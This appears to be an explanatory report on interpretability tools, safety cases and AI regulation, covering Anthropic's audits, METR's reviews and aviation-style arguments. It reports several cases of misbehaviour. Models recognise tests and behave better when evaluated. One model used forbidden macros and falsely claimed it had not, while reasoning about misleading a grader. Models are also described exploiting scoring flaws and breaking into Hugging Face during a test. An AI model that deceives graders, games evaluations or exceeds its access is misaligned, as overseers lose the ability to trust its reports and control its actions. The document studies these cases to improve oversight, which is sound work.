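Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the measure. A description succeeds if it contains enough information to identify the activity, even if it is false. In the sensor network, for example, readings of 0.6 and 0.1 set the first hidden unit to 0.5 and the second to 0. The description "the readings are 0.9 and 0.4" would be false, but it would give a perfect reconstruction because those readings produce the same activity.

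Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address this by also testing descriptions of a model's activity through interventions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number.

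Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered activity affects the choice. They question whether this activity is a belief about rewards, since a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond in the same way. This doubt matters most to an assessor when the description attributes a motive to the model.

### Better reconstruction and worse audits

Better reconstruction does not always make the descriptions more useful as explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by checking whether the descriptions could reveal information such as the period in which a book was written or a technique the model might be using on a maths problem. Every score improved over the first 100 rounds of training. From round 100 to round 500, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores on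 those two tasks fell.

Their explanation is that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information that improves reconstruction more. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise found that reconstructing a model's activity more accurately does not necessarily reproduce its behaviour more accurately.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having a judge model reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could only check statements about the text, but auditors care most about statements such as "the model is trying to hide a mistake", which cannot be checked against the text.

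### What Anthropic examined before releasing models

In September 2025, Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. To the company's knowledge, this was the first such audit of a leading language model. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version from partway through the later stages of training, then looked for the features whose activity changed most between an early version and the final one.

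Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those whose activity had grown most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The model seemed to have become more sensitive to signs that a situation was artificial. Feature activity had barely changed on ordinary documents.

The researchers then suppressed patterns of activity related to recognising a test. In some scenarios Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more willing to go along with harmful requests, so the original tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was. Even with the most damaging change they tried, it misbehaved no more than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that test recognition accounted for only part of the improvement over those models, and released Sonnet 4.5.

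None of the features with the largest changes were related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic did not treat this as proof that the model was honest. Features linked to harmful AI personas had also become less active, which Anthropic thought suggested a real improvement.

A second comparison used only the models' scores for each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

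With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one gets a score of 4. This exaggerates whatever training changed and can make a rare behaviour common enough to notice. The exaggerated version of Sonnet 4.5 identified tests more often and earlier. It also became blunt with users who stated incorrect facts, probably because training had made the model less inclined to flatter users.

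Researchers used natural language autoencoders to investigate problems that had already appeared in Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

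In another case, a tool was rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer. The researchers took them as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

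They also measured how often Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to being tested. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. This method flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

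More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that the rate would also fall if the pattern only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than a count of transcripts in which the model wrote explicitly that it was being tested, because it samples only 50 tokens of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

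Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activity during training. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands, but it used one and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. Descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about one. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar unspoken reasoning about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

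In these cases, the tools affected the search for faulty training data and the interpretation of test results. The case studies come from a company that builds both the models and the tools, and they don't show how many problems the tools missed.

Checking each new version of a model would take less work if developers could reuse the same interpretability tool. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model still works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in variance explained. The autoencoder's descriptions can be false even when variance explained is high, so a developer would still have to check whether they describe the new behaviour correctly.

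### Comparisons with simpler methods

In several comparisons, interpretability tools have done no better than methods that need fewer resources. Karvonen and colleagues found that three such tools didn't improve predictions of a model's behaviour, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each one. The tools sometimes supplied a useful fact, but in other cases they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

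Sparse autoencoders also did not reliably help, in any setup, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit scoring flaws. Natural language autoencoders helped the auditor find the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. However, the researchers had revised the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which probably favoured tools that supply it. When the auditor could search the early training data, it often found documents that pointed to the cause almost immediately, and adding natural language autoencoders brought no benefit.

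In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, Qwen3-8B identified a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had encoded but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B with either input. An assessor who only wants to know the writer's native language would do better to use Claude Opus 4.8, but its answer would not show what information Qwen3-8B had encoded.

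Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the negative result on prediction may have occurred because a model's activity contains little information about what it would have done with a different prompt, in which case no tool could extract it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* argues that studying activity can identify the internal steps through which a change takes effect, even if it doesn't improve predictions. That study covers only one setting and one kind of change.

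Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend a more limited use of descriptions, as a source of possible explanations to test by other means. Investigators often begin with no clear idea of why a model did something. The researchers doubt, for example, that anyone would otherwise have thought to ask whether the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian. A tool can be useful in this way even if it explains only part of a model and makes many mistakes, as long as someone checks its suggestions.

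### What a percentage of explained behaviour supports

An explanation that leaves out the four-unit sensor network's cap fails whenever the gap exceeds 2. If that happens on only 1% of inputs in service, a developer could still truthfully report that the explanation reproduces 99% of the network's behaviour.

A method can get a high reconstruction score and still miss a rare but dangerous pattern. Variance explained gives most weight to the patterns that vary most across the chosen texts, so a rare pattern may contribute almost nothing to the total. The score also covers only what the method tries to reconstruct, which for Anthropic's natural language autoencoders is a single layer.

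Such a percentage is useful for comparing two methods on the same model and texts. It doesn't carry over to another model, and an assessor can't combine Haiku's reconstruction error with the small model's replacement score to get an overall share explained. If a developer reports the share of prompts with a satisfying explanation, the assessor also needs to know who chose the prompts, who judged the explanations, and how many explanations passed an intervention test.

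A search that finds nothing wrong deserves even less weight. Lindsey and colleagues write that in a safety case it would be only very modest evidence against a model being dangerous, because their method could easily have missed the problem. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and the method detects such mechanisms 25% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%. If the method detected 95% of such mechanisms, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody has measured this detection rate for natural faults in a large language model, and reconstruction and replacement scores don't measure it.

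Evidence of a problem that the tools find can be convincing even if these percentages are low. The descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to look for mistranslated training examples, which they could then read for themselves.

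## Turning the evidence into a release decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the four-unit sensor network, it could be short:

| Part of the argument | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The output never exceeds 2 in service |
| Evidence | A proof about the network for every pair of readings, and tests on the aircraft's computer |
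| Reasoning | The aircraft runs the same network that the verifier checked, so the proof applies to it |
| Remaining doubts | The verifier may have a bug, and rounding may push the output slightly above 2 |

A reviewer has to examine the reasoning as closely as the evidence. For example, the two-unit network passed 30,000 tests, but these support a claim about its behaviour in service only if real sensor readings stay between 0 and 1. If the developer writes that assumption down, a reviewer who knows the sensors can object to it.

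Some engineers also list defeaters, which are specific reasons a step in the argument might be wrong. Späth and colleagues (2025, cited by Paul and colleagues) did this for three machine-learning systems.

### The argument for the runway-alignment system

The FAA and NASA are considering three "Overarching Properties" (Intent, Correctness and Innocuity) as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't cover. Paul and colleagues wrote an argument for each property and tried the arguments on their hypothetical level A runway-alignment system.

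The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own unit, which contains a filter and a neural network. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the line. A flight management computer combines the three sets of estimates, and the autopilot steers.

The researchers chose an existing network that takes grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Its 179,327 training images all show one simulated runway, seen from a camera on the right wing of one simulated aircraft. On test images, its combined squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night.

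To show Intent, the developer needs both sound requirements and training data that suit the foreseeable operating conditions. To show Correctness, the developer checks the trained network and the installed version on data the training team has not seen.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that its requirements don't cover. Paul and colleagues therefore have the developer list every behaviour of the network that could contribute to a hazard, including wrong answers on ordinary images, which are bound to occur occasionally. The developer must then write a requirement to deal with each behaviour, either for the network's own unit or for equipment that uses its output.

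| What can go wrong | How the example deals with it |
| --- | --- |
| Noise or a slight tilt in the image misleads the network | The training data must include all known variations that can affect the output |
| The image is unlike the training data | The filter rejects it, and the unit gives no estimate |
| The network misjudges an ordinary image | The flight computer announces a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row |

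If the list is complete and the developer has dealt with every item, nothing in the network can cause unacceptable harm. But Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that proving such a list complete is hard. Innocuity therefore has the same weakness as coverage of the operating domain, because both depend on what people thought to write down.

A reviewer could also object to the last row of the table. If two units make the same mistake, they agree, so the alarm does not go off. This could easily happen at night if all three units use networks trained on the same images. The sample requirements also have gaps. They require the network to output the angle but not the distance from the centre line, and they set no limit on the error, so the poor results at night would not violate them.

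Paul and colleagues offer these requirements only as illustrations. They also list open questions, including how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect the network's failures in service.

### The evidence for the two systems

Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network and a general-purpose language model differ in which kinds of evidence a developer can supply.

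| Evidence | Cruise-level network | General-purpose language model | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural coverage | Not required at level D | Only for the ordinary code around the model | Tests have exercised the code | What the model learned in training |
| Coverage of operating conditions | Yes, for a few numerical inputs | Partial, since no complete list exists | Testers have tried the listed conditions | Conditions nobody listed |
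| Failure counts | Yes, with a conventional algorithm to compare against | Yes, but often with another model as judge | An upper bound on the failure rate in similar use | Rarer failures and changes in use |
| Formal proof | Probably feasible, but not part of the evidence Collins described | Only for narrow properties of small networks or of the surrounding software | A property holds for every input in a region | Other properties and other inputs |
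| Scenario audits | Little need, given the short list of inputs | Yes, thousands of sessions | Comparisons between models, and examples of bad behaviour | Situations nobody tried, and tests the model recognises |
| Explanation of the internals | Not required at level D | Partial | The cause of some particular behaviours | Mechanisms that the tools miss |
| Checks during use | The pilot decides whether to follow the advice | Monitoring and filters | Less harm from each failure | Failures that nobody notices in time |

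The gaps in the argument for the cruise-level network are acceptable because a failure has only minor effects and a pilot reads every suggestion. A developer can't make the same argument for a language model that runs commands by itself for hours. None of the evidence in the table supports the claim that such a model is safe for everything people might ask of it, so the developer has to make a narrower claim, either about a particular use or about the most harm the model could do.

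### Should release depend on understanding?

Hubinger wants assessors to demand an understanding of a model because one with harmful aims can pass the same behavioural tests as a well-behaved one. Recent experience supports part of this argument. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

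*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposing view. It agrees that looking inside a model provides useful evidence, but rejects the demand that this evidence should decide whether anyone may use the model. It argues that regulators should approve a particular use of a model, monitor that use, and withdraw approval if it goes wrong.

Their first reason is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to solve one complex management problem correctly. Either a general approval or a general ban would therefore be too broad.

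Their second reason is that society already relies on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how the surgeon's brain reaches decisions. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability, and a procedure for revoking the licence. Konrad and colleagues stress that they are comparing institutions, not suggesting that a model resembles a person.

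One weakness of the analogy, even as a comparison of institutions, is that a model handles far more cases than a surgeon. Suppose each makes a particular mistake in 1 of every 1,000 cases. A surgeon who performs 300 operations a year makes the mistake about once every three years, and a review can follow the first one. A model with ten million uses a day makes it about 10,000 times on the first day. Monitoring can still limit the damage, but only if someone recognises the failures quickly and each can be put right.

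An examiner can also learn more from testing a surgeon than from testing a model. People who can repair one artery can usually repair a similar one, and examiners have long experience of how human skill carries over between tasks. Konrad and colleagues' first reason is that a model's skill carries over much less predictably. They address this by approving only narrow uses, which helps when the use is narrow but helps less with an agent meant to do anything the user's computer allows.

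Finally, a surgeon who means well during the exam usually means well afterwards, and colleagues have years of supervised work in which to notice one who doesn't. A model, however, may behave better when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. People scored 0.92, and chance is 0.5.

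They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims, and they call such evidence necessary where no other signal is reliable. This narrows the dispute considerably, because hidden aims are what Hubinger is worried about.

They still deny that understanding is enough. They cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal activity much better than the model's output dealt with them, a gap of 53 percentage points. The researchers could see the information but could not get the model to act on it. This is a good argument against treating interpretability as a way to repair models, but a weaker one against using it to decide on release, because a regulator can refuse to approve a model with a known fault that nobody can repair.

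The two sides differ most over what to allow while interpretability remains incomplete. If every use required understanding the model, a regulator would have to reject one that sorts invoices, even if a clerk checked each result. Konrad and colleagues would allow that use. But they would refuse approval wherever nobody has a plausible way to check the output, and the model could then only advise a named person responsible for the decision. Applied consistently, this rule would exclude many of the tasks that companies now give to agents.

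### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues turn their proposal into a report with six parts, which they call Verification Coverage.

| Part | Question | Suggested evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved use? | Share of logged requests inside the stated scope |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and data on how accurate the checkers remain as models improve |
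| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures and changes after release? | A statistically valid monitoring plan |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the records |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | An appeal route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | What would lead to withdrawal? | Thresholds set in advance, a named decision-maker, and the time taken to act |

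Each part scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes and meets every condition except that nobody has decided what would make the hospital stop using it. The average score is 5/6, or 83%, but the lowest is 0, so the hospital doesn't get approval. The rule prevents a developer from making up for a missing safeguard with better test scores. A score of 1 on every condition allows a regulator to consider the use but does not oblige the regulator to approve it.

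Structural coverage and coverage of the operating domain measure how much has been tested, but Verification Coverage uses "coverage" in a different sense, which can mislead. Five of its six parts concern arrangements around the model, and its "domain coverage" measures how much of the real use is authorised, whether or not anyone has tested it. A company could therefore meet all six conditions with a thin set of tests, unless the reviewer asks for more under "verifier strength". Measuring domain coverage also requires logs of real use, so the developer can only estimate it before a first release.

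Konrad and colleagues rated five existing regulatory systems as high, medium or low on each of the six parts, and every system had at least one low rating. For example, medicine was weak on monitoring and employment was weak on revocation. In a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. Konrad and colleagues say such a gap would block approval under their rule. The surgeon's regulator may work well, but regulators of medical software are the closer comparison, and they don't yet meet the proposed standard.

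The proposal also assumes that a company is putting a model to a particular use, but some dangerous behaviour happens before any company does so. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to require approval for the developer's testing and internal use too.

### How one outside review went

No regulator approves language models the way the FAA approves aircraft equipment. The closest thing to a published safety case is a report in which a developer argues that its models' risks are acceptable, sometimes with an outside review. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on harmful aims and contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

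Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". It also says that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in the classifiers that screen for misuse, and that it revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after finding the gap.

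For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The misalignment Anthropic already knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts is expected to do little harm.
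5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the known and the context-dependent kinds.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind that appears everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The argument has separate steps that a reviewer can challenge. A reviewer could start with the third claim, which Anthropic supports with four others, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and tests of those models' alignment. Anthropic rates the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each claim alone, but together the four have to support "very unlikely".

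Combining the four pieces of evidence works if they are largely independent. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four independent, reassuring pieces reduce that chance to 0.3%. If all four depend on the same tests, and the model recognises those tests, they count as one piece and the chance falls only to 7.7%. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

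METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

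So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. This matters because an argument that relies on models' limited ability will stop holding as they improve, which may already be happening. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion.

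The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and no conclusion changed before publication. The internal version contained examples, left out of the public one, that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

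METR got much more access for a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take its judgement on trust, including its reading of evidence that it says had several plausible interpretations.

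Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks talk of auditing safety cases is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check the reasoning and judge the investigators.

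None of these reviews decided a release. METR published its October verdict three months after the period it covered, and a worse verdict would not have obliged Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a dispute about such an obligation. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

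### What the law requires

As of late 2026, several laws require developers of the most capable models to assess risks and publish information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in the American states, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audits. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the European dates for high-risk uses.

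| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Already | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027 or August 2028 | Manage risks, keep documentation, provide human oversight and monitor after release |
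| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of the duties in the table requires reaching a particular level of test coverage or explaining how a model works internally before release. Konrad and colleagues observe that the European rules for high-risk uses require checks on a system's performance but not access to its mechanism.

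The EU's AI Act sets somewhat similar requirements for high-risk uses. Article 10 requires data that are sufficiently representative and reflect the setting where people will use the system. This resembles EASA's checks on data, but Article 10 gives no list of conditions to count. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, which is closer to the information a pilot needs than to the understanding Hubinger has in mind.

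The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is closer still to a safety case. Developers who sign it agree to explain in writing why a model's remaining serious risks are acceptable, and to name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. METR's October review suggests that one such condition is a much more capable next model. Signatories also agree to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is the nearest equivalent in these rules to an aircraft maker's search for unintended functions.

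The state laws require a developer to write and publish a framework, but leave much of its content up to the developer. If an Illinois auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its framework, the auditor can ask for a coverage map or a tested explanation only where the developer has promised one. Congress could also replace parts of these laws. In 2026, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that, according to Mowshowitz, would have overridden a significant amount of state law.
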